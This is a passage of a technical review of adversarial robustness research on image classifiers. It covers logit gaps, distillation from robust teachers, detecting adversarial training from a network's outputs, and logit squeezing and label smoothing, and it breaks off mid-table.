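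The explanation also accounts for an exception. B rose to between 1.8 and 2.5 when the attacker pushed the picture towards the class with the lowest logit. Few pictures have a lowest logit close to the highest, so small perturbations rarely succeed in these attacks. In ordinary attacks, the class with the second-highest logit was the first to overtake the top class in more than 95% of successes with ε below 50 on the 0–255 scale.

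For pictures within one network, Cubuk and colleagues' account is consistent with the ratio of logit gap to sensitivity, S. If S varies little from picture to picture, the pictures with the smallest gaps are the easiest to attack. Their account does not imply that a network with larger gaps is more robust than another, because S differs between networks. Adversarial training lowers S by a larger factor than it lowers the gaps, so it can increase robustness while producing more near-zero gaps.

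For the ImageNet networks, the power law held for budgets below about 0.2 on the 0–255 scale, a fortieth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. At 0.2, a standard network, NASNet-A, had a lower adversarial error than two networks trained on single-step attacks, which did better only at larger budgets. Near-zero gaps may therefore account for most errors at tiny budgets but may not be very informative about robustness at 8/255.

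### Seguin and colleagues' solvable model

Seguin and colleagues tried to derive the link between small gaps and robustness mathematically. A real network's logits are too complicated, so they replaced them with simpler "surrogate" logits. For each training picture, they kept the network's top logit and predicted class, then chose the remaining logits to make the cross-entropy stationary, so that small changes to those logits would barely change the loss. They used a third-order approximation of the loss so that they could solve for these logits.

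The exact loss has no such stationary point, because lowering a wrong class's logit always reduces the loss. The published solution for correctly classified pictures does not appear to make the approximate loss stationary either. With ten classes and a top logit of 5, it puts the other nine logits at about 0.00004. The approximation is built around zero, where its slope matches that of the exact loss, and lowering the nine logits together from there reduces both losses at a rate of about 0.06 per unit. The surrogates are therefore better understood as a convenient assumption that the other logits are near zero than as a prediction about trained networks.

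For misclassified pictures, Seguin and colleagues found that solutions exist only when the top logit exceeds 3.5. They noted that the top logits of adversarially trained networks average close to 3.5. This is weak evidence for the model, because 3.5 is a lower bound and they compared it with an average. If the average over all pictures is close to 3.5, many top logits must be below 3.5, and misclassified pictures tend to have the lowest ones. The logits' zero point is also arbitrary, so the bound has meaning only relative to the assumed values of the other logits.

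The next step is to attack the surrogates. Seguin and colleagues consider one step of length ε along the loss gradient and assume that the logits respond in a straight line. They estimate the response from a linear map fitted between the training pictures and the surrogate logits. For a correctly classified picture, the attack then reduces the gap by

(1 − e) Ω_c G_c² + e Ω_w G_w² + 2e Ω_w G_w H (N − 2)/(N − 1)

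Here e is the training error rate and N is the number of classes. G_c is the logit gap on correctly classified pictures. On misclassified ones, G_w is the predicted class's lead over the correct class, and H is the correct class's lead over the rest. The coefficients Ω_c and Ω_w contain the budget. Seguin and colleagues say the coefficients otherwise depend only on the training pictures.

Every term multiplies two logit differences, so doubling all the logits quadruples the reduction in the gap. Seguin and colleagues concluded that attacks disproportionately harm networks with large gaps, and that a network that fits its training images perfectly and with large gaps will not be robust.

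### Does the quadratic loss survive rescaling?

This conclusion conflicts with the rescaling example. If a developer doubles every logit, any given perturbation shrinks the gap by exactly twice as much, but the gap has also doubled, so the same share of it disappears. If the reduction quadrupled, the doubled network would be easier to attack, even though it makes the same prediction as the original on every input.

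The mistake comes from the factor that fixes the length of the attacker's step. Before simplification, the change in the logits is

Δz = ε J Jᵀd / ‖Jᵀd‖

where J records how each logit responds to each pixel value and d how the loss responds to each logit. Doubling the logits doubles J. The numerator contains J twice and grows fourfold, but the denominator contains it once and doubles, so the change in the logits only doubles. Any change in the length of d cancels out. Seguin and colleagues absorb the denominator into their coefficients and then treat those as independent of the logits, which leaves the square. Cubuk and colleagues' version of the calculation keeps the denominator and doesn't have this problem.

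The same holds in the invented example. An attack at the full budget reduces the standard network's gap of 14 by 62.7. After rescaling, the gap is 3 and the attack reduces it by 13.4. The reduction is therefore smaller by a factor of 4.7, the same factor as the gap. Under the quadratic rule, it would have been smaller by a factor of about 22.

The model is also limited as an account of adversarial training. Its surrogate logits come from the loss on clean images, and the attack happens only afterwards. The estimated gradients come from the same logits, so they shrink in proportion when all the logits shrink. The model therefore does not explain why the gradient gap would fall faster than the logit gap, as Shafahi and colleagues measured.

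### Are small gaps necessary for robustness?

Rescaling can widen an adversarially trained network's logit gaps without changing its robustness, so Seguin and colleagues' claim that a robust network requires small gaps overall is false if taken literally. Small gaps are not sufficient for robustness either, since techniques such as logit squeezing can shrink them directly.

A weaker and more plausible claim is that when developers train with cross-entropy and don't rescale the logits afterwards, robust networks tend to have small gaps because they are still often wrong under attack. If so, small gaps don't cause robustness, and a method that reduced those errors could produce wider gaps.

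Attempts to widen the gaps deliberately have had mixed results. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that training a network to increase the difference between the correct class's probability and those of the other classes made it more robust against several attacks. Cubuk and colleagues had earlier penalized uncertain predictions, which widened the gaps on MNIST and improved accuracy against attackers who could use the network's own gradients. Accuracy did not improve significantly against black-box attacks, which use perturbations made on another network. This is a common sign of gradient masking, where attacks fail because the gradients have become uninformative, even though the vulnerable pictures still exist.

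## Comparing the two networks image by image

Rescaling a network's logits doesn't change which images have the widest gaps between logits or how the classes are ordered on each image. If adversarial training only changed the size of the logits, a standard network and an adversarially trained one would rank images and classes in the same way. Comparing the rankings therefore shows whether the networks differ in more than scale.

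### Which pictures get high confidence

Seguin and colleagues ranked all the CIFAR-10 test pictures of one class, such as the 1,000 frogs, by each network's confidence. They counted a picture as ranked very differently if its two ranks were more than about 500 places apart, which is half the maximum distance. They did this for all ten classes, with three networks of each kind.

On average, standard and adversarially trained networks ranked 11.8% of the pictures very differently. Two adversarially trained networks differed this much on only about 1.1%, so chance differences between training runs can't explain the larger figure. The two kinds of network still have a good deal in common, since unrelated rankings would differ this much on about 25% of the pictures.

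Temperature can slightly change how pictures rank by confidence when there are more than two classes, but ranking by logits gave similar results. Mistakes may matter more, because the comparison included misclassified pictures and the adversarially trained networks made nearly five times as many errors as the standard ones. Some of the 11.8% are probably pictures that only the adversarially trained network got wrong.

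Seguin and colleagues also looked at the frog images on which the two networks differed most. The adversarially trained network was most confident when the frog's shape stood out against a plain background. The standard network was also confident on many cluttered pictures. This is an impression from looking at examples rather than a measured result.

### The order of the other classes

A network's logits also rank the classes for each picture. The classes ranked just below the first matter because they are the most likely errors. For both kinds of network, the classes with high average logits on correctly classified pictures were also the ones the network most often predicted when it was wrong.

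Seguin and colleagues compared these orders using the average overlap. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the top i classes of two networks, the average overlap to depth k is

AO@k = (1/k) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / i, with i running from 1 to k

Suppose one network's order is cat, dog, frog, deer and another's is cat, frog, dog, deer. Their first choices match, their first two share one class, and their first three contain the same classes. The average overlap to depth 3 is (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or 0.83. Two unrelated orders of ten classes would average 0.2 at depth 3 and 0.55 at depth 10, so only scores at the same depth are comparable.

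On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks overlapped much more with each other than with standard networks in how they ordered the classes. Seguin and colleagues tested whether this was simply because these networks all tend to, for example, put dog second on pictures of cats. They compared one network's order on a picture with another network's order on a different picture of the same class. In this comparison, the adversarially trained networks overlapped less than the standard ones did, so their agreement depends on the particular picture and not only on its class.

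The pattern partly reversed on CIFAR-100. Standard networks overlapped more with each other than adversarially trained networks did at depths below ten, and less at greater depths. Accuracy may partly explain this, because two networks that are each right on 76% of pictures must choose the same class on at least 52% of them, while two that are each right on 49% need not agree on any. Adversarially trained networks still overlapped more with each other than with standard networks, and their orders varied more between pictures of the same class.

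All these networks were ResNet-18s. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, compared different architectures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using budgets that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation. As the budget used in training rose, pairs of networks chose the same class less often on ordinary images. Larger budgets usually lower clean accuracy, and less accurate networks can disagree more often, so this finding doesn't directly contradict the earlier CIFAR-10 result. But it makes agreement with a known robust network a less reliable sign of adversarial training when the architectures differ.

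Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the last layer, which computes the logits, and found that retraining it made predictions more alike. Other evidence suggests that robust networks can be more similar internally than their predictions imply. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of different architectures were insensitive to many of the same changes to a picture, though the similarity depended on the adversarial training method.

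### Features that several classes share

The other classes' logits might matter partly because classes share features. A network's last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the network's internal features, so a feature that responds to wheels can raise the logits of both car and truck. That feature helps separate both classes from frog but does little to separate them from each other.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, measured how much networks rely on cross-class features. For each class, they listed each feature's average contribution to the class's logit on attacked test pictures. They then computed the cosine similarity between the lists for each pair of classes and added up the positive values. With ten classes and each pair counted in both directions, the maximum is 90.

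| Stage of adversarial training (CIFAR-10, budget 8/255) | Similarity score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Most robust checkpoint | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| Last checkpoint | 9.0 | 42.5% |

Wei and colleagues attribute this to ordinary labels, which penalise any probability on truck when the picture shows a car. Late in training, the network can reduce its loss on the training pictures by relying less on wheels and more on features found only in cars. In a simplified three-class model, they proved that training discards the features shared between classes once the allowed perturbation exceeds a certain size, even though using them would make the classifier more robust. Labels that give the wrong classes some probability raise that threshold.

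The score does not by itself measure robustness, since the last checkpoint has a lower score than epoch 10 but higher robust accuracy. Wei and colleagues also report much lower scores for standard networks, but they measured those on clean images, so the scores are not directly comparable.

### Copying a robust network's logits

Distillation trains one network, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, found that distillation can pass on robustness even if the student trains only on clean images. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher had 44.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 student of that teacher reached 40.1%, while a student of a standard teacher scored 0%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also found that a robust teacher was essential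 when students copied internal features instead of logits.

The teacher's outputs on clean images must therefore contain something that helps a student become robust. Seguin and colleagues looked for it by altering the logits before training the student to match them.

1. Run an adversarially trained teacher on each training picture with several batches, crops and flips, and average its logits to get one fixed target per picture.
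2. Alter the targets.
3. Train a new ResNet-18 on clean pictures to minimise the absolute differences between its logits and the targets.
4. Attack the student and measure its robust accuracy.

The invented example below shows the alterations for a picture of a cat that the teacher mistakes for a dog.

| Target | Cat | Dog | Deer | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Top logit kept in place, the rest shuffled | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
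| The same, with the mistake corrected | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Robust teacher's values in a standard teacher's class order | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Every row contains the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the top logit is always 3 and the logit gap is always 1. The alterations change which class gets which value but leave both distributions unchanged.

| Target the student copied | Accuracy on clean pictures | Robust accuracy |
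|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Top logit kept in place, the rest shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust teacher's values in a standard teacher's class order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

Shuffling the other nine logits reduced the student's robust accuracy by more than half. Keeping the top three in place preserved almost 80% of that accuracy, and keeping the top seven preserved about 99%. Much of the student's robust accuracy therefore depends on the order of the logits below the largest one.

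Correcting the teacher's mistakes, which changed about a fifth of the targets, removed nearly all the robustness that had survived the shuffling. Seguin and colleagues conclude that the mistakes contained information about which classes resemble each other. The corrected targets may instead force the student to rely on fragile details to correctly classify pictures that the robust teacher got wrong.

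The last row is harder to interpret. A standard network usually classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, so adopting its class order also corrects most of the robust teacher's mistakes. That correction alone was enough to lower robust accuracy to 0.1%, so the last row doesn't show that the standard teacher's ranking of the other classes is also unsuitable. A better test would keep the robust teacher's top class and take only the order of the other nine from the standard teacher.

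### The effect of adding the correct labels

Two other studies suggest that correct labels can undo the benefit of a robust teacher. Goldblum and colleagues trained a small network, MobileNetV2, to copy a robust teacher on CIFAR-100. Giving the correct labels 5% of the weight in the loss raised the network's clean accuracy from 25.5% to 75.9% but lowered its robust accuracy from an already low 1.3% to 0.02%.

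On CIFAR-10, the same kind of student reached 21.7% robust accuracy when it was trained only to match the outputs of a robust WideResNet. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, used a nearly identical teacher but gave the labels half the weight. Their student reached 92.6% accuracy on clean images, compared with 85.6% for the first, but only 6.0% robust accuracy. Other differences between the two studies may have contributed to the gap.

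### Why a failed student proves little

In Seguin and colleagues' experiments, matching the distribution of top logits and gaps in the targets was not enough to pass on robustness to the student networks. This doesn't rule out a robust network that produces the altered logits, because the targets specify outputs only at the training images, while robustness also depends on the outputs for nearby images.

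If the regions within 8/255 of each training picture don't overlap, a function can return a picture's target logits everywhere in its region. Such a function can match any of the altered targets, and no attack within the 8/255 budget can change its answer on a training picture. This doesn't show that a trained network could do the same on new pictures, but the targets don't rule it out.

The training method also affects whether a student succeeds. When Seguin and colleagues used a teacher from epoch 100, copying its logits gave a robust accuracy 25 percentage points higher than copying its softmax probabilities. The students may also have failed to reproduce the intended distribution on new pictures, since a random shuffle is unpredictable outside the training set.

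Shao and colleagues showed how much a network's response to small changes in each picture matters. On ImageNet, they attacked networks with pixel changes of up to 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 teacher classified 59.4% of the attacked pictures correctly, but a ResNet-18 student trained on the teacher's outputs and the correct labels classified only 1.5% correctly. The student reached 37.5% when it also had to match the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to the pixels, which the logits on clean pictures don't determine.

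### Robust teachers that pass on little robustness

In Seguin and colleagues' experiments, students of a teacher taken from epoch 20 of its training reached almost 40% robust accuracy, while students of one from epoch 200 reached 0%. Teachers trained past epoch 100 were still robust on test pictures, but students copy a teacher's outputs on training pictures, where its gaps had become as large as a standard network's. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) likewise found that teachers whose training stopped early produced the most robust students.

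Recent work has found the same problem when students train on perturbed pictures. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) report that a teacher with 73.7% robust accuracy produced a student with 44.1%, while a teacher with 56.9% produced one with 52.2%. The less helpful teachers were more confident on pictures perturbed to fool the students. Because teachers differ in many ways, Lee and Chung also kept one teacher fixed and mixed increasing amounts of the correct labels into its outputs. The student's predictions under attack became steadily more sensitive to the choice of training data, which they link to overfitting.

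Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to particular training pictures. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in six ways, and all 60 failed on the same 5,217 pictures. For the much larger WRN-34-10 architecture, the number was 1,559. A large teacher can therefore be confident on pictures that a small student cannot learn to classify robustly. In their simplified model, the student then matches the teacher by memorising irrelevant details, which an attacker can exploit.

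Across five distillation methods, students of a teacher that was uncertain on unlearnable pictures averaged 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 40.7% for students of a confident teacher. In a more controlled test, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable training pictures with unlearnable ones. Robust accuracy fell for the confident teacher's students but stayed stable for the uncertain teacher's. This fits the effect of correcting mistakes in Seguin and colleagues' experiment, where the altered targets also required the right answer on pictures the robust teacher had failed to learn.

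## Testing whether an unknown classifier was adversarially trained

The measurements so far come from networks whose training the researchers already knew. A test has to infer a network's training from its outputs. For this purpose, each network is one observation, even if ten thousand pictures give a precise estimate of its mean gap. Seguin and colleagues compared only three networks of each kind per dataset. Three of each can be enough to show that the two distributions differ, but not to estimate how often a threshold between them would misclassify a new network.

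### Building the test

1. Find out which classes the unknown network distinguishes, and gather pictures of them that it is unlikely to have met in training.
2. Collect standard and adversarially trained reference networks for the same dataset, covering as many architectures, training recipes and training lengths as possible.
3. Run every reference network on the same pictures and reduce its outputs to one number, such as the mean gap.
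4. Set aside some whole architectures and recipes. On the remaining networks, choose a threshold that gives an acceptable share of false alarms.
5. Apply the threshold unchanged to the networks set aside. Record the share of adversarially trained networks it catches and the share of standard ones it wrongly flags.
6. Run the unknown network on the same pictures and compare its number with the threshold.

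Splitting the reference networks at random in step 4 would make the test look better than it is. Networks that differ only in their random seed would end up on both sides of the split, so the validation would be a poor measure of how well the test works on unfamiliar designs.

Training the reference networks is the most time-consuming step. Seguin and colleagues needed 18 hours for each adversarially trained ResNet-18, so training a hundred of them would occupy one machine for 75 days. It is faster to start with the collection that Grabinski and colleagues released, which contains standard counterparts for the adversarially trained networks in their study.

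### What researchers have inferred from outputs

There appears to be no published figure for how accurately adversarial training can be detected from a network's outputs. The closest evidence comes from attempts to infer other facts about a network.

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) assembled 11,282 MNIST classifiers of varied design, all built from networks with at least 98% accuracy. The paper used 5,000 of them to train a "metamodel", a network that predicts 12 attributes of another network from that network's outputs on 100 fixed images. On 1,000 other classifiers, the metamodel was right 73.4% of the time, compared with 34.9% for guessing.

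Some of the 12 attributes concern how the developers trained the network. The metamodel detected dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, with 94.6% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). It identified the optimisation algorithm with 71.8% accuracy and the batch size with 50.4%, where guessing would give 33.3% for each. Some training choices can therefore be detected from a network's outputs. Adversarial training was not among the attributes, but a tester could add it. Since it changes the logits so much, it may be easier to detect than batch size.

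The metamodel did worse on unfamiliar kinds of network. When Oh and colleagues trained it on networks with two or three layers of each type and tested it on networks with four, it kept 77.1% of its advantage over guessing. It kept 64.2% when the test networks had been trained with both an unfamiliar optimiser and a larger batch size.

Changing the dataset reduced accuracy more. *DREAM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method using reference networks trained on cartoons. It was about 80% accurate for another cartoon classifier but only about 40% accurate for classifiers trained on photographs or sketches, which is close to guessing. To fix this, *DREAM* trains reference networks on several styles of picture with the same classes, then learns features of the outputs that don't depend on the style. The nine attributes listed in an earlier version of the paper (Li, Yu and colleagues,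 2023) don't include adversarial training either.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *FBI*, identified modifications to classifiers, including one defence, using only the predicted labels. They tested 35 ImageNet classifiers and modified copies of them. Once they had correctly identified the original classifier, they could tell which of six kinds of modification its owner had applied in 82.5% of cases, using 500 pictures, compared with 16.7% for guessing. One of the six was randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies several noisy copies of a picture and combines the answers. But the 82.5% is an average over all six, and the method requires a copy of the original classifier. Maho and colleagues mention adversarial retraining as a possible modification but did not include it among the six. A network trained adversarially from scratch has no unmodified original to compare it with.

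*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) and *LiteGuard* (2026) both use fingerprinting to tell pirated copies of a network from independently trained networks. Standard and adversarially trained networks would both count as independent if trained from scratch, so success at this task is not evidence that fingerprinting can detect adversarial training. *LiteGuard* computes a weighted sum of a network's outputs and learns the weights from examples of pirated and independent networks. A tester might be able to adapt it by learning the weights from standard and adversarially trained networks instead.

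### Choosing a statistic

A learned metamodel needs many reference networks. With only a few dozen, a single statistic chosen in advance is less likely to overfit.

| Statistic | Does temperature change it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean top logit | Yes | Adding a constant to all the logits changes it too |
| Mean logit gap | Yes | Depends heavily on the dataset |
| Share of gaps below 1 | Yes | Depends heavily on the dataset |
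| Skew of the gaps | No | Some standard networks have the same long upper tail |
| Class-order agreement with known robust networks | No | Less reliable when architectures differ |

Since rescaling changes the gaps without changing robustness, a tester might prefer a statistic that ignores scale, such as the share of gaps that are small relative to the network's own median. In Ullah and Khojasteh's standard networks, the 10th percentile is 27% of the median on CIFAR-10 and 13% on CIFAR-100. If an adversarially trained network's gaps were most common at zero and tailed off exponentially, roughly the shape that Seguin and colleagues found, its 10th percentile would be 15% of its median. That is well below the standard CIFAR-10 network's figure but slightly above the CIFAR-100 network's, so this statistic might not work at all on CIFAR-100. Ignoring scale also discards the size of the gaps,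 which accounts for much of the difference between the two kinds of network.

To test an unknown network by class-order agreement, a tester can compute its average overlap with several known robust networks and subtract its average overlap with several known standard ones. Using only images on which all the networks choose the same top class keeps differences in accuracy from affecting the result.

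A logit statistic should identify adversarial training better than clean accuracy does, because accuracy is easier to measure if the images have labels. Accuracy alone would perfectly separate Seguin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. It would be less reliable for the networks Grabinski and colleagues studied, because in some pairs the standard network was less accurate than the adversarially trained one. Such pairs can be used to test whether the logits add information beyond accuracy.

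### What each level of access reveals

The metamodel accuracies in this table are averaged over Oh and colleagues' 12 attributes, so they show how informative each kind of output is in general, not how well it reveals adversarial training.

| What the network returns | What the tester can compute | Metamodel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | All five statistics | Not tested |
| All probabilities | Gaps and class order, but not the top logit | 73.4% |
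| Ranking of the classes | Class order only | 69.7% |
| Top class | None of the five | 39.5% |

If the top two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.02, their ratio is 47.5, and the logit gap is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 3.9. If a service rounds probabilities to four decimal places, a runner-up below 0.00005 appears as zero, and the tester learns only that the gap is more than about 9.9. More than half the gaps of Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR-10 network are above that limit, so the tester could not calculate the mean gap but could still count the gaps below 1 or 5.

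A provider may also alter the probabilities on purpose. Ullah and Khojasteh's defence against copying adds a penalty to the log-probabilities, limited for each picture so that the top class never changes. This can make a standard network's gaps look much smaller than they are without changing its accuracy.

Replacing the probabilities with a ranking of the classes lowered the metamodel's score by less than four points. The ranking therefore contained much of the information, at least for these attributes on MNIST.

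A single label gives no information about the gap, and even many labels on ordinary pictures give little, because accurate networks mostly agree on them. Pictures on which known networks disagree are more useful. With 100 pictures chosen at random, Maho and colleagues recognised 79.4% of modified copies of a network at a false-alarm rate of 5%. They recognised 95.2% when they used pictures on which known networks disagreed.

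A tester who sees only labels could instead submit perturbed pictures. Perturbations made to fool one standard network often fool others. In Oh and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, perturbations made on ResNets raised the error rate of another ResNet from 30% to 87%, and that of DenseNets, a different design, from 29% to 77%. An unknown network that resists such perturbations may be adversarially trained. But perturbations made on SqueezeNets, a family of small networks, raised the DenseNets' error rate to only 35%, so the tester should try perturbations from several architectures before treating resistance as strong evidence of adversarial training.

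### What misleads the test

All five confounders in this table can cause both kinds of error when the test relies on the size of the gaps.

| Confounder | False positive: a standard network looks adversarially trained | False negative: an adversarially trained network looks standard | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps | A temperature below 1 widens them | Compare with a statistic that ignores scale |
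| Dataset difficulty | The threshold comes from an easier dataset | The threshold comes from a harder dataset | Train the reference networks on the same dataset |
| Architecture | The design keeps confidence low | A large network that makes few errors under attack may keep wide gaps | Validate on architectures left out of the threshold setting |
| Length of training | The developers stopped before the gaps had grown | Long training widened the gaps, mainly on training pictures | Include reference networks from several stages of training |
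| Pictures used in training | The reference networks trained on the test pictures but the unknown network did not | The unknown network has memorised the pictures | Use new pictures, and run the reference networks on them too |

Temperature errors are likely in practice because calibration usually brings the gaps of the two kinds of network closer together. With labelled pictures, a tester can fit a temperature to every network, including the unknown one, before comparing gaps. This removes the effect of the developer's choice of temperature, but it also makes each network's average confidence roughly match its accuracy. The gaps may then add little information beyond the network's error rate.

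The architecture problem extends beyond the few designs that keep confidence unusually low. Grabinski and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ReLU, the most common activation function, raises a network's confidence whether or not its predictions are right. They also found that confidence depends on the activation function and on how the network reduces the resolution of its internal features. If all the standard reference networks use ReLU, the test could mistake a standard network with a different activation function for an adversarially trained one.

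A student network trained to copy an adversarially trained teacher's logits on clean images would probably test positive too, even though it was never trained on perturbed images. This false positive matters less to someone who mainly wants to know about robustness, because such a student can be fairly robust. Techniques that shrink the logits directly, such as logit squeezing, can cause false positives in networks that aren't robust.

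### When adversarially trained networks are rare

Even an accurate test can be wrong about most of the networks it flags if few of those tested are adversarially trained. Suppose, hypothetically, that a test catches 95% of adversarially trained networks and wrongly flags 5% of standard ones. If a company applies it to 10,000 networks, of which 2% are adversarially trained, it would be expected to flag 190 adversarially trained networks and 490 standard ones, so about 72% of the flagged networks would be standard.

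| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Standard | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 flagged networks are adversarially trained, or about 28%. A negative result is correct 99.9% of the time, but labeling every network standard would be correct 98% of the time. In a pool with equal numbers of each kind, such as a research collection of matched pairs, 95% of the test's positive results would be correct. The precision measured on such a collection therefore doesn't apply to networks in general use.

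Each positive result multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The odds start at 2 to 98 and rise to 38 to 98, which is again 28%. A second positive result, from a test with the same error rates, would raise the probability to 88% if the two tests' errors were independent. The mean gap and the share of gaps below 1 don't have independent errors, because a temperature that distorts one distorts the other. Class-order agreement is a better second test to combine with either, though an unusual architecture could still cause errors in both.

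Lowering the false-alarm rate also helps, but a tester would need many standard networks to confirm that it is low. For 90% of positive calls to be right in this pool, the test could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of standard networks. If a test raises no false alarms on n independent networks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Confirming a rate of 0.2% would therefore take about 1,500 standard networks with no false alarms. With 71 networks and no false alarms, the true rate could still be about 4%, and Grabinski and colleagues' collection has fewer than 71 distinct standard networks. It may be more practical to screen with the logits first, then attack the 680 flagged networks to measure their robustness directly.

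## Small logits without matching robustness

A network can have small logits without adversarial training. Several training methods shrink logits on purpose, partly because researchers hoped that copying this feature of adversarially trained networks would also copy their robustness. The resulting networks did well against weak attacks, but much of their apparent robustness disappeared under stronger ones.

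### Three ways to shrink the logits

Label smoothing changes the training labels. An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and the others 0. Smoothing mixes it with an even split over all K classes:

target = (1 − α) × ordinary label + α/K

With ten classes and α = 0.2, the target is 0.82 for the correct class and 0.02 for each of the others. Cross-entropy is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.82/0.02), or about 3.7, whereas with ordinary labels it keeps falling as this gap grows. At α = 0.95, the best gap is only 0.42.

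Trained networks follow these targets closely. In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, Summers and Dinneen (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a target of 0.25 for the correct class. With that target, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln 3, or 1.1. The network's logits spanned a range of about 1.2, compared with 20 without smoothing.

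Logit squeezing leaves the labels alone and penalises large logits directly:

loss = cross-entropy + β‖Z‖

Here ‖Z‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared logits in a batch, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Logit pairing penalises the difference between a network's logits on a clean picture x and on a perturbed copy x′. Developers usually add it to adversarial training:

loss = adversarial training loss + λ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

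Logit pairing is meant to make the network respond in the same way to a picture and its perturbed copy. However, halving all the logits also cuts the penalty to a quarter, without making the network any harder to attack. Summers and Dinneen show this by expanding the penalty into ‖z(x)‖² − 2z(x)·z(x′) + ‖z(x′)‖², where the first and last terms are logit squeezing penalties. The three terms cancel if the two sets of logits are identical, so pairing shrinks the logits only while perturbations still change them.

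Smaller logits do not always bring a matching gain in robustness. Adding logit pairing to adversarial training reduced the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. When Summers and Dinneen added logit squeezing instead, they obtained slightly more than half of pairing's improvement in robust accuracy. Adding squeezing on top of pairing made the network less robust.

### A cheap substitute for adversarial training?

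Shafahi and colleagues proposed smoothing and squeezing as much faster replacements for adversarial training. Neither worked alone. On MNIST, three networks trained with different amounts of smoothing classified over 99% of clean digits correctly, but none after 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.3. Smoothing reduced the gradient gap, but the logit gap also collapsed, so the ratio between them did not improve. A squeezed network also scored 0% under attack, but this is weaker evidence against squeezing because the network classified only 64% of clean digits correctly and had evidently not trained properly.

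Adding random Gaussian noise to the training images changed Shafahi and colleagues' results. Noise alone gave less than 14% accuracy under the same attack, but noise with squeezing gave 79.1%, and noise with heavy smoothing and much longer training gave 83.6%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network still did better, at 93.2%. The noisy squeezed networks also had wider logit gaps than a standard network, so even a direct penalty on logits doesn't guarantee small gaps.

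On CIFAR-10, the substitutes appeared to outperform adversarial training. The table shows accuracy after 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. One version of the attack raises the cross-entropy, and the other directly lowers the correct class's logit relative to the highest logit among the other classes.

| Network | Clean pictures | Cross-entropy attack | Logit attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing (β = 10) with noise | 90.5% | 52.3% | 49.7% |
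| Smoothing (α = 0.95) with noise | 90.7% | 53.9% | 40.7% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.9% |

Shafahi and colleagues summarised accuracy under attack as about 50% for their methods and 47% for adversarial training. But the smoothed network's accuracy fell 13 points when the attacker switched from cross-entropy to another loss, while the adversarially trained network's changed by only one. A large difference between losses suggests that the cross-entropy attack misses perturbations that would fool the network.

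Another smoothed network, with α = 0.9, has a listed accuracy of 33.9% after a 20-step attack but 2.0% after a single-step attack of the same maximum size. This is odd because more steps should make an attack stronger. Similar networks scored around 70% against one step, so the 2.0% may be a misprint. If it is correct, the network had almost no robustness.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested the squeezed network in the table against stronger attacks. Nine random restarts lowered its accuracy from 52.3% to 49.9%, and 1,000 steps lowered it to 40.9%. They acknowledged that it was then less robust than the adversarially trained network.

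They argued that gradient masking was not the cause, because an attack with no limit on the perturbation reduced accuracy to 0% and the loss looked smooth around eight test images. These checks rule out only severe masking. Such an attack can succeed even with poor gradients, and the 1,000-step attack had already found many perturbations that the 20-step attack missed.

On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a network trained with logit squeezing fell from 37.1% under a seven-step attack to 26.0% under a 200-step attack. An adversarially trained network did worse, falling from 20.1% to 16.5%, but it had been trained against only a two-step attack. Shafahi and colleagues reported only cross-entropy attacks for this comparison.

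### What survived stronger attacks

Summers and Dinneen tested how much of each method's robustness survived, using ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. They attacked the networks with PGD and with SPSA, which compares a network's outputs at nearby points to estimate slopes, so it doesn't need gradients. Their combined method adds mild smoothing, squeezing, a modified form of pairing and blended training images to adversarial training.

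| Training method | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing only | 34.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
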